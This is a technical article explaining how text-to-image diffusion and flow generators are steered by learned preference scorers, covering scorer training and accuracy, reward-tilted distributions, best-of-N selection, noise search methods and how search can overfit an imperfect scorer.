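# Steering image generators towards the pictures that learned scorers prefer: selection, training and distillation

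## How image generators work and how learned scorers judge their output

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images from the web. The photographs and captions in these collections vary in quality, and so does the generator's output. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists common problems: the wrong number of objects, people with extra or missing limbs, styles that most viewers dislike, and harmful content.

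Many developers therefore add a second network, the scorer, which takes a picture and its prompt and returns a numerical score for how good the picture is. The literature also calls the scorer a reward model or a verifier. Developers can use the score to pick the best of several pictures or to change the generator so that it makes more high-scoring ones. The base model is the generator as it was before a scorer was used.

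### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both begin with random noise and turn it into an image bit by bit. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey, give the flow version, which is the easier one to write down. Take a training image x₁ and a field of random noise x₀ of the same size, and blend them:

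xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

At t = 0.25 the blend is three-quarters noise. The straight line from the noise to the image has the direction x₁ − x₀, and the network v must predict that direction from the blend, the time t and the prompt c. Training minimises the average of ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖². To make a new picture, the sampler draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions, dxₜ/dt = v(xₜ, t, c), from t = 0 to t = 1. It does this in finite steps, running the network at each step and moving a little way along its prediction.

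One big jump would take much less computation, but it would produce an average of the possible images. Suppose that half the training images for some prompt have a black pixel in a given place and half have a white one. The starting noise holds no information about which it will be, so the prediction with the smallest squared error points towards the average, and a single jump produces grey, which none of the training images has there. A short step leaves the blend slightly nearer to black or to white. The next prediction shifts in the same direction, and after enough steps the pixel is black or white. The same process determines every edge, face and shadow in the picture at the same time.

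In a diffusion model, the network predicts the noise in a noisy image, and the sampler removes part of it at each step. Xu and colleagues took a generator that used 40 steps and, at each step, computed and scored the image that would result if the sampler stopped there. Up to about step 15, every picture scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, the better ones began to score higher, and after step 30 the scores distinguished good pictures from bad. Early steps fix the layout and late steps the detail, so a scorer has little to judge until late in the process.

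According to Liu and colleagues, generating a single image takes dozens to hundreds of steps. Each step is a full pass through a large network (FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, has 12 billion parameters), and the steps must run one after another because each needs the previous step's output.

To reduce computation, most generators work in a latent space, where a small grid of numbers, called a latent, represents each image. A separate network, the encoder, compresses images into latents. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open family of generators, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each (786,432 numbers) becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each (16,384 numbers). The generator does all its denoising in the latent space, and a decoder converts only the final latent into pixels. Nearly all scorers take pixels as input, so the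 decoder must run before they can score a picture.

One more piece of machinery sits in almost every sampler. Followed plainly, the recipe above tends to give pictures only loosely tied to the prompt. The standard correction is classifier-free guidance. During training, developers blank out the prompt for a fraction of the examples, so that one network can make predictions with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler moves along

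v(xₜ, t, ∅) + w·[v(xₜ, t, c) − v(xₜ, t, ∅)],

where ∅ is the empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. With w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction. With w = 7 the difference that the prompt makes counts seven times over. Pictures follow the prompt more closely and gain contrast, and they lose variety. The second run also doubles the bill: fifty steps now take a hundred network evaluations.

People's choices between guidance scales suggest that they want more from pictures than resemblance to the training data. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) recorded the choices of people using a public image-making website and found that pictures made at a guidance scale of 9 usually beat pictures made at 3. Yet high guidance scales worsen the Fréchet Inception Distance, long the standard measure of image quality. This distance compares the statistics of generated images with those of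 real ones, without using the prompts. The paper also ranked nine generators on 100 everyday captions. The ranking by Fréchet Inception Distance correlated with human judgement at −0.900, and the ranking by the paper's own scorer at 0.917. Nine generators is a small sample, but such a strong negative correlation is hard to explain as noise.

### Learning from choices

Asking people to grade pictures from one to ten gives unreliable numbers, since one person's seven is another's five. Most preference datasets instead show a person two pictures for one prompt and record the choice. The standard way to get a score out of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers picture x₁ to picture x₂ to be

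P(x₁ ≻ x₂ | c) = σ(r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, c) − r(rejected, c)).

If a scorer gives one picture 1.2 and another 0.4, the difference is 0.8. σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of people would choose the first picture. If the person in the dataset chose the first picture, the loss is 0.37. If they chose the second, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards each other, eventually reversing their order if enough similar choices favour the second picture.

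This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every picture for a given prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary and can vary from one prompt to the next. The code repository for HPSv2, a popular scorer, therefore includes a warning to compare scores only between pictures for the same prompt.

Researchers test a scorer by its pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the higher score to the picture that people chose. Random guessing gives 50%. No scorer can reach 100%, because people disagree about which picture is better. Xu and colleagues found that two of their paid annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers on 71.2%.

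### The main scorers and how well they agree with people

The oldest scorers were not trained on people's choices between generated pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on web images and their captions to place a picture and its caption close together as vectors. The similarity between a picture's vector and a prompt's vector serves as a score for how well the picture fits the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor adds a small network on top of CLIP's image vector, trained on people's ratings of images, to rate a picture's beauty. It does not use the prompt. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested both scorers on four preference test sets. On ImageReward's test set, CLIP agreed with people on 57.1% of pairs and the aesthetic predictor on 57.4%. On the newest of the four, CLIP's agreement fell to 48.6%, slightly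 below chance.

Three scorers from 2023 became standard. All three are pretrained image-text networks fine-tuned on human choices, and they differ mostly in who made those choices. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took prompts written by real users and gathered four to nine pictures for each. Trained annotators rated every picture for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the pictures, which produced 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts. ImageReward is built on BLIP, a relative of CLIP that combines image and text features before computing the score. ImageReward's accuracy on unseen prompts was 65.1%, about the rate at which two annotators agreed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a paper on prompt-following, reports that ImageReward puts more weight than PickScore on the match between picture and text, and attributes this to the annotation procedure.

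Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on choices made by visitors to their website. Visitors typed a prompt, received two pictures, and chose one or declared a tie; a new picture then replaced the loser. The training set held 583,747 such choices from 4,375 people, and fine-tuning a large CLIP model on it took less than an hour on eight processors. PickScore matched the users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts. Kirstain and colleagues called this superhuman, but the experts were their friends and colleagues, who had to guess from the prompt alone what a stranger wanted. The test set also had only 500 examples, so each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points. The results suggest that PickScore predicts a stranger's choice about as well as another person would. Kirstain and colleagues also found that when PickScore and CLIP disagreed, PickScore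 often scored the prettier picture higher, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built HPSv2 by collecting 798,090 choices and fine-tuning CLIP on them. HPSv2.1, which used cleaner data, followed in 2024. In their repository, Wu and colleagues report accuracies on their own test set of 83.3% for HPSv2 and 84.1% for HPSv2.1, compared with 78.1% for a single human. A scorer can beat a single person because the test labels pool several people's rankings. The scorer learns something like the average taste, from which each person's own taste differs. On a second test set, with pictures from ten better generators, HPSv2.1 reached 74.8% and a single human 65.4%.

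A scorer's high accuracy on one test set is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The aesthetic predictor, which never receives the prompt, gets 76.8% on HPSv2's test set, almost as high as a single human. Many of those pairs must differ so clearly in looks that the prompt hardly matters. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the different aspects of preference. They gathered 918,315 choices under four headings (aesthetics, match to the prompt, detail, and overall quality) and trained a CLIP-based scorer, MPS, that can score pictures on each. MPS also did poorly on pictures from newer generators, with an accuracy of 64.3%.

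Ma and colleagues attributed that kind of drop to old training pictures and weak underlying networks. Their dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons, covers 16 generators, and includes real photographs to mark the top of the scale. Nine to nineteen annotators judged each pair, except for a portion taken from the choices of users of Midjourney, a commercial generator. Their scorer, HPSv3, replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It also predicts a mean and a spread for each score instead of one number, which moves the predicted probability towards one half for doubtful pairs and reduces the damage from mislabelled ones. HPSv3 reached 76.9% accuracy on HPDv3, compared with 65.6% for PickScore and 65.3% for HPSv2. Most of that gain came from the bigger network. CLIP reached 63.5% under the same training, while Qwen2-VL-7B reached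 76.3% with the ordinary loss, and predicting the spread added the remaining 0.6 percentage points.

By 2026 HPSv3 was also becoming outdated. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that HPSv3's scores for a single prompt were closer together for pictures from Qwen-Image, a strong generator absent from HPSv3's training data, than for pictures from the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which made it harder to choose between them. HPSv3++ added 212,000 new training pairs, all from Qwen-Image, with separate labels for looks and for match to the prompt. A second stage trained the scorer to adjust its scale to the quality of the generator and to how far the generator's own training had advanced. Accuracy on HPDv3 rose to 86.7%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the second stage.

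In HPDv3, the two pictures in a pair often come from different generators, and one is plainly better. When a scorer picks among several drafts, or when a generator trains on its own output, all the candidates come from one generator and the differences are finer. On the new pairs, which also come from a single generator, HPSv3 scored 74.5% for looks and 73.3% for match to the prompt. These figures overstate its accuracy, because the dataset excludes human labels that both HPSv3 and a second automatic judge rejected.

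| Scorer | Underlying network | Human choices | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIP | none | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetic | CLIP | ratings only | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
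| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | revised HPSv2 data | 66.8 | – | 84.1 | – |
| MPS | CLIP | 918,000 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B | HPSv3 data plus 212,000 | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | 86.7 |

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. HPDv2 is the dataset used to train HPSv2. The HPSv2.1 row comes from Wu and colleagues, the last row from *HPSv3++*, and the rest from Ma and colleagues. Random guessing scores 50 except in the Pick-a-Pic column, where Kirstain and colleagues gave half marks for ties and random guessing scored 56.8.

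A vision-language model can be used to score images in several ways. HPSv3 adds a small network that reads the model's internal features and outputs a score. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do the same on a far larger scale in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, with a 27-billion-parameter model and about five million votes from Arena, a website where the public compares the output of competing models. Another method is to ask the model whether the image is a good one for the prompt and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Others have the model write an assessment before it gives a score; RewardDance, described by Liu and colleagues, does this with models of up to 26 billion parameters. *DiT-Reward* (2026) instead uses a diffusion network, which can score latents directly, without the decoder. It reached 77.6% on HPDv3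 but was less sensitive to the wording of prompts than HPSv3.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scorers can tell what is in a picture. It reversed the usual test by pairing one picture with two prompts, one right and one wrong, so that beauty could not help. On spatial relations such as "A is above B", CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all scored between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no preference training, scored 97.0%. Su and colleagues concluded that training on preferences weakens a model's ability to read a picture. They treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting point, whereas Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two versions. However, a smaller model that Su and colleagues fine-tuned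 themselves also lost visual understanding, which supports their conclusion. They attribute the loss to ordinary preference pairs, in which the better-looking picture wins often enough for a model to use looks as a shortcut. Mixing in pairs with one picture and two prompts repaired much of the damage without lowering preference accuracy.

### Scores from rules

Some rewards do not depend on people's taste. GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt introduced in 2023, uses short prompts that a program can check a picture against. A prompt may specify two objects, a number of objects, a colour or a position. For a prompt such as "a photo of three clocks", an object detector draws a labelled box around each object it recognises, and the program counts the boxes labelled "clock". For "left of", it compares the positions of the boxes. Each picture passes or fails, and a generator's GenEval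 score is the share of its pictures that pass. Rewards for lettering work similarly, but use text-recognition software instead of an object detector.

Such a reward measures the ability that PickScore and HPSv2 lack, and it does not depend on anyone's preferences. However, it covers only what the detector can identify and is no more accurate than the detector. It also ignores how attractive the picture is, so an ugly picture of three clocks passes as easily as a beautiful one.

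Checklists fall between the two kinds. Ban and colleagues had a language model break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions. A vision-language model then answers each prompt's questions about the picture generated from it, and the score is the share answered yes. This extends rule-based scoring to open-ended prompts that no detector could check, but it relies on another learned model for the answers. They use it alongside their preference scorer, because votes on whole pictures carry little information about one missing object in a long prompt.

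### A shared target: the reward-tilted distribution

Given a score, the crudest aim would be to produce, for each prompt, the single picture that scores highest. Every user with the same prompt would get the same picture, and any error in the scorer would count in full. Several methods aim for something milder. They keep the base model's range of pictures and shift the odds towards the ones with high scores:

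p∗(x | c) ∝ p_base(x | c) · exp(λ·r(x, c)).

This is the reward-tilted distribution, where λ sets how strongly the score counts. At λ = 0 the generator's distribution is unchanged, and as λ grows it concentrates on the highest-scoring pictures.

Suppose that for some prompt the base model makes only two types of picture. Type A has probability 0.7 and score 0, and type B has probability 0.3 and score 1. With λ = 2, the weights become 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.7 for A and 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 for B. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.92, gives probabilities of 0.24 for A and 0.76 for B. With λ = 5, B's probability would be 0.98.

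The formula is the exact answer to a common training problem. Su and colleagues write the usual objective of reinforcement learning for generators as the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence of the trained generator from the base model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Write Z for the sum that normalises the tilted distribution, and set λ = 1/β. The objective for a generator p then rearranges to

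average score − β·KL(p ‖ p_base) = β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p∗).

The first term on the right does not depend on p, and the second has its maximum, zero, when p equals p∗. In the example, λ = 2 means β = 0.5. The objective is 0.30 for the base model, 0.40 for a model that makes only type B, and 0.54 for the tilted mixture, which is the highest value any mixture can reach.

Tilting only reweights the pictures that the base model can make, so no score can raise the probability of a picture from zero. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect the tilted distribution, because the constant cancels out in Z, just as it does in the Bradley-Terry loss. But multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying λ by that constant. HPSv2's average scores for 22 generators all lie between 23 and 28, while HPSv3's for another set run from −0.24 to 10.55, so a λ that changes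 the distribution slightly with one scorer can change it drastically with another. When scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, λ = 1 has a natural meaning. Tilting then multiplies the base model's odds of making one picture rather than another by the odds that people would choose the first over the second.

There are three ways to steer a generator's output with a score. The simplest is selection, which draws several pictures from the unchanged generator and keeps the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. Distillation trains a fast generator to imitate in one to four steps what a slow one does in dozens, and the score can be part of the training signal.

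In all three places the scorer stands in for human judgement. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards "imperfect proxies". HPSv3, for example, puts roughly one pair in four in the wrong order, even though its test set favours pairs on which people agree. Some of the errors are systematic, since scorers overlook malformed objects and favour certain styles and kinds of people. The tilt acts on mistaken scores just as it does on deserved ones. With λ = 2, a picture that the scorer overrates by one point becomes e², or about seven, times as likely relative to the rest as its true quality would warrant.

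## Drawing many images and keeping the best-scored one

Selection leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The usual method is best-of-N sampling, also called reranking, which draws N pictures per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The scorer used to choose the picture is called the picker. The judge is a separate model or person that decides whether the chosen picture is good.

Best-of-N needs no training, so a developer can adopt a new picker the day it is released and return to the plain generator by setting N to 1. The picker only has to produce a number, so it can be an object detector that counts clocks as well as a preference scorer. Because the weights never change, every picture that reaches the user is one the base model could have drawn. The drawback is that every prompt takes N times the computation of drawing one picture.

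### From 512 samples to 2,048

*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's DALL·E, a network of 12 billion parameters. It generated each picture as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 possible codes, rather than by diffusion. For every caption it made 512 pictures, and a CLIP model selected the one that matched the caption best. In a test on everyday captions, panels of five people compared the selected pictures with those of an earlier generator, DF-GAN. The majority found DALL·E's picture more realistic 90.0% of the time and closer to the caption 93.3% of the time. Because each DALL·E picture was the best-scored of 512, these figures measure the combined performance of the generator and the CLIP selection.

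Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SANA 1.5*, drew up to 2,048 pictures per prompt. They first considered using the extra computation for more denoising steps, but their generator's pictures stopped visibly improving after about 20 steps, and later steps did not correct objects that an early step had misplaced. Drawing a new picture gives the generator another chance to get the layout right.

Finding a picker was harder. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, too few for long prompts. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the same picture differently from run to run and, when choosing among several, favoured the one shown first. Xie and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small vision-language model on two million examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a picture matches its prompt. This picker, VILA-Judge, compares the pictures in a knockout tournament. A picture with a "yes" beats one with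 a "no", and if both get the same answer, the one with the more confident answer advances. Selecting pictures this way raised the GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96.

That result is close to a best case. VILA-Judge was trained on prompts written in GenEval's style, though not on the benchmark's own prompts, so it learned to judge nearly the same thing that GenEval measures. The method also needs far more computation than ordinary use allows. Xie and colleagues report that their 4.8-billion-parameter generator draws 0.26 pictures per second on one A100 processor, and at that speed 2,048 pictures take about 2.2 hours.

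### How far selection moves the output

Take a picture x, and let u be the share of the base model's pictures for the same prompt that score no higher than x. Best-of-N returns x when one of the N draws is x and the other N − 1 all score lower. If no two pictures tie, this gives

p_N(x | c) = N·u^(N−1) · p_base(x | c).

With N = 16, the highest-scoring pictures become 16 times as likely as before, and a picture of median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. No picture can gain more than a factor of N, however badly the scorer overrates it, whereas the reward-tilted distribution has no such cap. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter and there is no λ to set.

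The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of the factor N·u^(N−1) over the selected pictures, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For a selected picture, u is the largest of N random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so log u averages −1/N and the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

Many papers on language models have treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound:

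KL(p_N ‖ p_base) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

The bound is nearly exact when the N draws rarely repeat an output, and loose when outputs repeat. It is loose in the earlier example with two types of picture (A with probability 0.7, the higher-scoring B with 0.3). Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24. B therefore has probability 0.76, which is the same mixture that tilting produced with λ = 2. The KL divergence is 0.45 nats, while the bound is 0.64. Beirami and colleagues stated their result for language models, and note that later work by Mroueh extended it to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models.

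| N | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate against a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8% |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | 99.95% |

The win rate is the chance that the selected picture outscores a fresh draw from the base model, according to the scorer used to select it. Beirami and colleagues showed that it cannot exceed N/(N + 1) when N pictures are drawn. Going from 16 pictures to 512 takes 32 times as much computation and less than triples the bound on the KL divergence.

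The best score grows just as slowly. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, drew 500 pictures for each of 200 prompts and found that the best score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures, whether they scored with CLIP, the aesthetic predictor or ImageReward. With ImageReward, the average score was 0.94 for one picture, 1.41 for the best of 54 and 1.52 for the best of 390, so the last 336 pictures added less than a quarter of what the first 54 had.

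### Searching over the starting noise

Several refinements try to get more out of each network evaluation. In the standard flow sampler, only the starting noise is random, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. For a given prompt, choosing a picture therefore amounts to choosing its starting noise. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to search for good starting noise.

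Random search is simply best-of-N. Zero-order search starts from one random noise, called the pivot, and makes a few variants at a fixed distance from it. It generates and scores a picture from each variant, takes the best variant as the new pivot, and repeats. "Zero-order" means that it uses scores but no gradients. Path search makes its changes partway through the denoising:

1. Draw a few noises and partly denoise each one.
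2. Make several copies of each half-finished picture and add different fresh noise to each copy, which sets it back a little.
3. Denoise every copy to a point beyond where it was before, score a preview of the finished picture, and keep the best few.
4. Repeat until no noise is left, then return the picture with the highest score.

The preview is xₜ + (1 − t)·v(xₜ, t, c), the result of jumping from xₜ straight to the end in one step. It is blurred early on and sharpens as t approaches 1.

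Ma and colleagues ran all three on FLUX.1-dev with the 200 prompts of DrawBench, a general-purpose test set. Each search could use 2,880 network evaluations, enough for 96 complete pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash graded every picture from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality. Without search, the average grade was 84.29.

| Picker | Random search | Zero-order search | Path search |
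|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIP | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| All three, by average rank | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Random search did best with every picker, though by small margins. The choice of picker made a larger difference than the choice of search. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues used the combined picker with PixArt-Σ, a much smaller generator than FLUX.1-dev. PixArt-Σ with search reached a grade of 85.62, compared with 84.29 for FLUX.1-dev without search, and used about 9% of the computation that FLUX.1-dev needs for a single picture.

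If the scorer is differentiable, the system can use a gradient instead of trial and error. It generates a picture, scores it, and computes how to change each number in the starting noise to raise the score. It then moves the noise slightly in that direction and generates again. According to Ma and colleagues, this typically takes too much computation for large models, because the calculation has to run backwards through every denoising step. On ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into classes, they found that it had no significant advantage over zero-order search.

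ReNO, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues published in 2024, avoids most of this overhead by using one-step generators, where the gradient passes through the network only once. The ImageNet comparison used a many-step generator, so it provides little evidence about one-step generators. Repeated gradient steps can also push the noise into a region that random sampling almost never reaches. Random noise with 16,384 numbers, as in the early Stable Diffusion models, almost always has a length close to 128 (the square root of 16,384), and the generator was trained only on such noise. ReNO therefore adds a penalty for unusual lengths. Without some restraint like this, the guarantee that the base model could have drawn every output holds only in theory.

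### Discarding weak candidates midway

Best-of-N finishes every picture, including those that go wrong partway through. Particle methods and tree searches instead score previews during denoising and shift computation to the more promising candidates.

A particle method keeps a set of half-finished pictures, the particles, and continues each in several random ways. At every step, SVDD keeps the continuation whose preview scores highest. CoDe does the same, but only at intervals. Sequential Monte Carlo instead chooses which continuations to keep at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × preview score), to approximate the reward-tilted distribution rather than maximize the score.

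All of these methods need randomness during denoising. The standard flow sampler has none, so two copies of one particle would end as the same picture. *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding noise at each step and correcting the direction of travel so that the distribution of pictures at each moment stays the same. It also switches to the noise schedule of diffusion models, which makes the continuations differ more. The sampler moves on as soon as it finds a continuation that scores higher than the current picture, and carries the unused evaluations over to later steps.

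They tested this on FLUX with 121 complicated prompts and 500 network evaluations per prompt, enough for best-of-N to draw 50 pictures in ten steps each. They selected pictures with VQAScore, one of the scorers based on a vision-language model's probability of answering "Yes". With the added noise, the particle methods scored higher than best-of-N and path search, and the full method scored highest. Changing the noise schedule also raised the scores from a second model that was not used for selection. In a test on counting objects, the share of pictures with the right numbers was four to six times the base model's.

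*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats denoising as a tree. Its breadth-first search advances many candidates together, dropping the weak ones and sometimes copying the strong ones. Its depth-first search follows one candidate at a time. If the preview's score falls below a threshold, the search adds noise back and tries again from there, so difficult prompts get more attempts. On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of colours, shapes, textures and object relationships, depth-first search beat best-of-N with as little as half the computation. However, the search selected images with the same scorer that the benchmark uses for evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that the search raises a given score efficiently, but not whether the images would also improve under a different scorer.

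### Comparing the methods at equal running time

Most of these comparisons count only the generator's network evaluations, but the scorer also has to run on every preview, usually after the decoder has turned it into pixels. Riise and colleagues found that scoring a picture took 14 milliseconds with CLIP, 25 with ImageReward and 500 with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Their generator took 800 milliseconds to make a whole picture.

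In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each method the same time, up to 300 seconds per prompt, and averaged the quality of its results over that period. Plain best-of-N beat zero-order, breadth-first and depth-first search in all nine combinations of three generators and three benchmarks. With FLUX.1-dev on GenAI-Bench, best-of-N averaged 0.60, zero-order search 0.57, depth-first search 0.51 and breadth-first search 0.44. In other combinations, the margin was as small as 0.01. On the smallest generator, breadth-first search was slightly ahead at large budgets when they counted network evaluations, but fell behind when they counted seconds. They did not test the full method of Kim and colleagues.

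In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), Bhatnagar also found little benefit from more sophisticated search methods. One method scored 32 early previews, and another tried noise close to that of the best picture so far. With the same compute as best-of-16, each improved accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

Rawal and colleagues concluded that the time is better spent on more candidates. Their method, Flash-BoN, makes quick drafts by stopping early, skipping some of the network's layers, and estimating other layers' output from previous steps. It then completes only the best draft at full quality. This raised the average score for FLUX.1-dev on GenAI-Bench from 0.60 to 0.68, although the smallest generator gained only 0.01. Methods with more varied candidates also tended to produce better final pictures, with a correlation of 0.75.

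The evidence for guided search is stronger with generators that, like DALL·E, build a picture from discrete tokens. Riise and colleagues used Infinity-2B, which draws a picture at 13 successive scales from coarse to fine. Their beam search keeps the few best beginnings at each scale and completes each in several ways. Completions with the same beginning share its computation, so 195 pictures took 1,365 network evaluations instead of the 2,535 that best-of-195 needs. The average ImageReward score was also higher, at 1.59 against 1.48. Both methods score 195 pictures, so the advantage does not come from more time spent scoring. But ImageReward was used both to choose the pictures and to evaluate them, and on the independent checks of T2I-CompBench++ the gains over best-of-195 were mostly between zero and 0.03.

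### Overfitting the picker

Better search finds pictures with higher scores, but the scorer makes mistakes. Ma and colleagues introduced the term "verifier hacking" for searches that exploit those mistakes. On ImageNet, they selected pictures by how confidently a classifier recognised the requested class, which made the pictures easier to recognise but more alike. On DrawBench, selecting with the aesthetic predictor raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered the CLIP score from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting with CLIP raised the CLIP score to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68.

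Riise and colleagues measured the effect of changing the picker while keeping the generator, the number of pictures and the judges the same. They drew 195 pictures per prompt with Infinity-2B and used the automatic checks of T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the earlier benchmark.

| Property | No picker (one picture) | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | ImageReward | Those three, by average rank | LLaVA-OneVision |
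|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Spatial relations | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Counting | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Complex prompts | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The aesthetic predictor made textures and spatial relations worse than in a single unselected picture, while using 195 times the computation. ImageReward did best on colour, shape and texture but hardly improved spatial relations, which is consistent with Su and colleagues' finding that it judges them no better than chance. A scorer that cannot distinguish left from right selects at random with respect to position, so a larger N does not help. LLaVA-OneVision raised the spatial score by 0.10. ImageReward's lead on colour, shape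 and texture may be partly due to the benchmark, which checks those properties with a version of BLIP, the network on which ImageReward is built.

Using the same scorer to pick images and to judge them hides the problem. In tests by Rawal and colleagues, Flash-BoN with ImageReward as the picker improved the ImageReward score by 270%. The corresponding gains were 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. The 270% is partly an artefact, because ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary and a small starting score can make the percentage gain large. But the score also levelled off after only a few candidates, and Rawal and colleagues suspect that ImageReward comes to favour a narrow range of images and no longer distinguishes between candidates. When general vision-language models picked the images, scores rose by between 6% and 14% on every judge.

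Selection by a vision-language model favours the mistakes that such models overlook, so even a separate judge can share the picker's errors. Bhatnagar had people check pictures that an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model had chosen from sets of 16. A second vision-language model, from a different family, accepted 34.7% of the choices that people had called wrong. It accepted 18.8% of the wrong pictures from a fine-tuned generator used without selection.

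In defence of search, Ma and colleagues argue that the damage is limited because the generator has not changed. Where the aesthetic picker lowered the CLIP score, the drop was only about 2%, and their Gemini judge still preferred the selected pictures to unselected ones. The factor-of-N cap also supports this for plain best-of-N, where the worst outcome is a poor choice among pictures that the base model makes anyway.

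They also proposed local search as a remedy. Zero-order and path search stay close to their starting points, so they should be less likely to find the picker's errors. On ImageNet this did preserve more variety, but the evidence from text-to-image generation is weaker. With the aesthetic picker, the CLIP score was 0.69 after both random and zero-order search and 0.70 after path search, so staying local made almost no difference. The Gemini judge gave random search the highest grades throughout. Local search seems to reduce overfitting mainly by optimising the picker's score less strongly.

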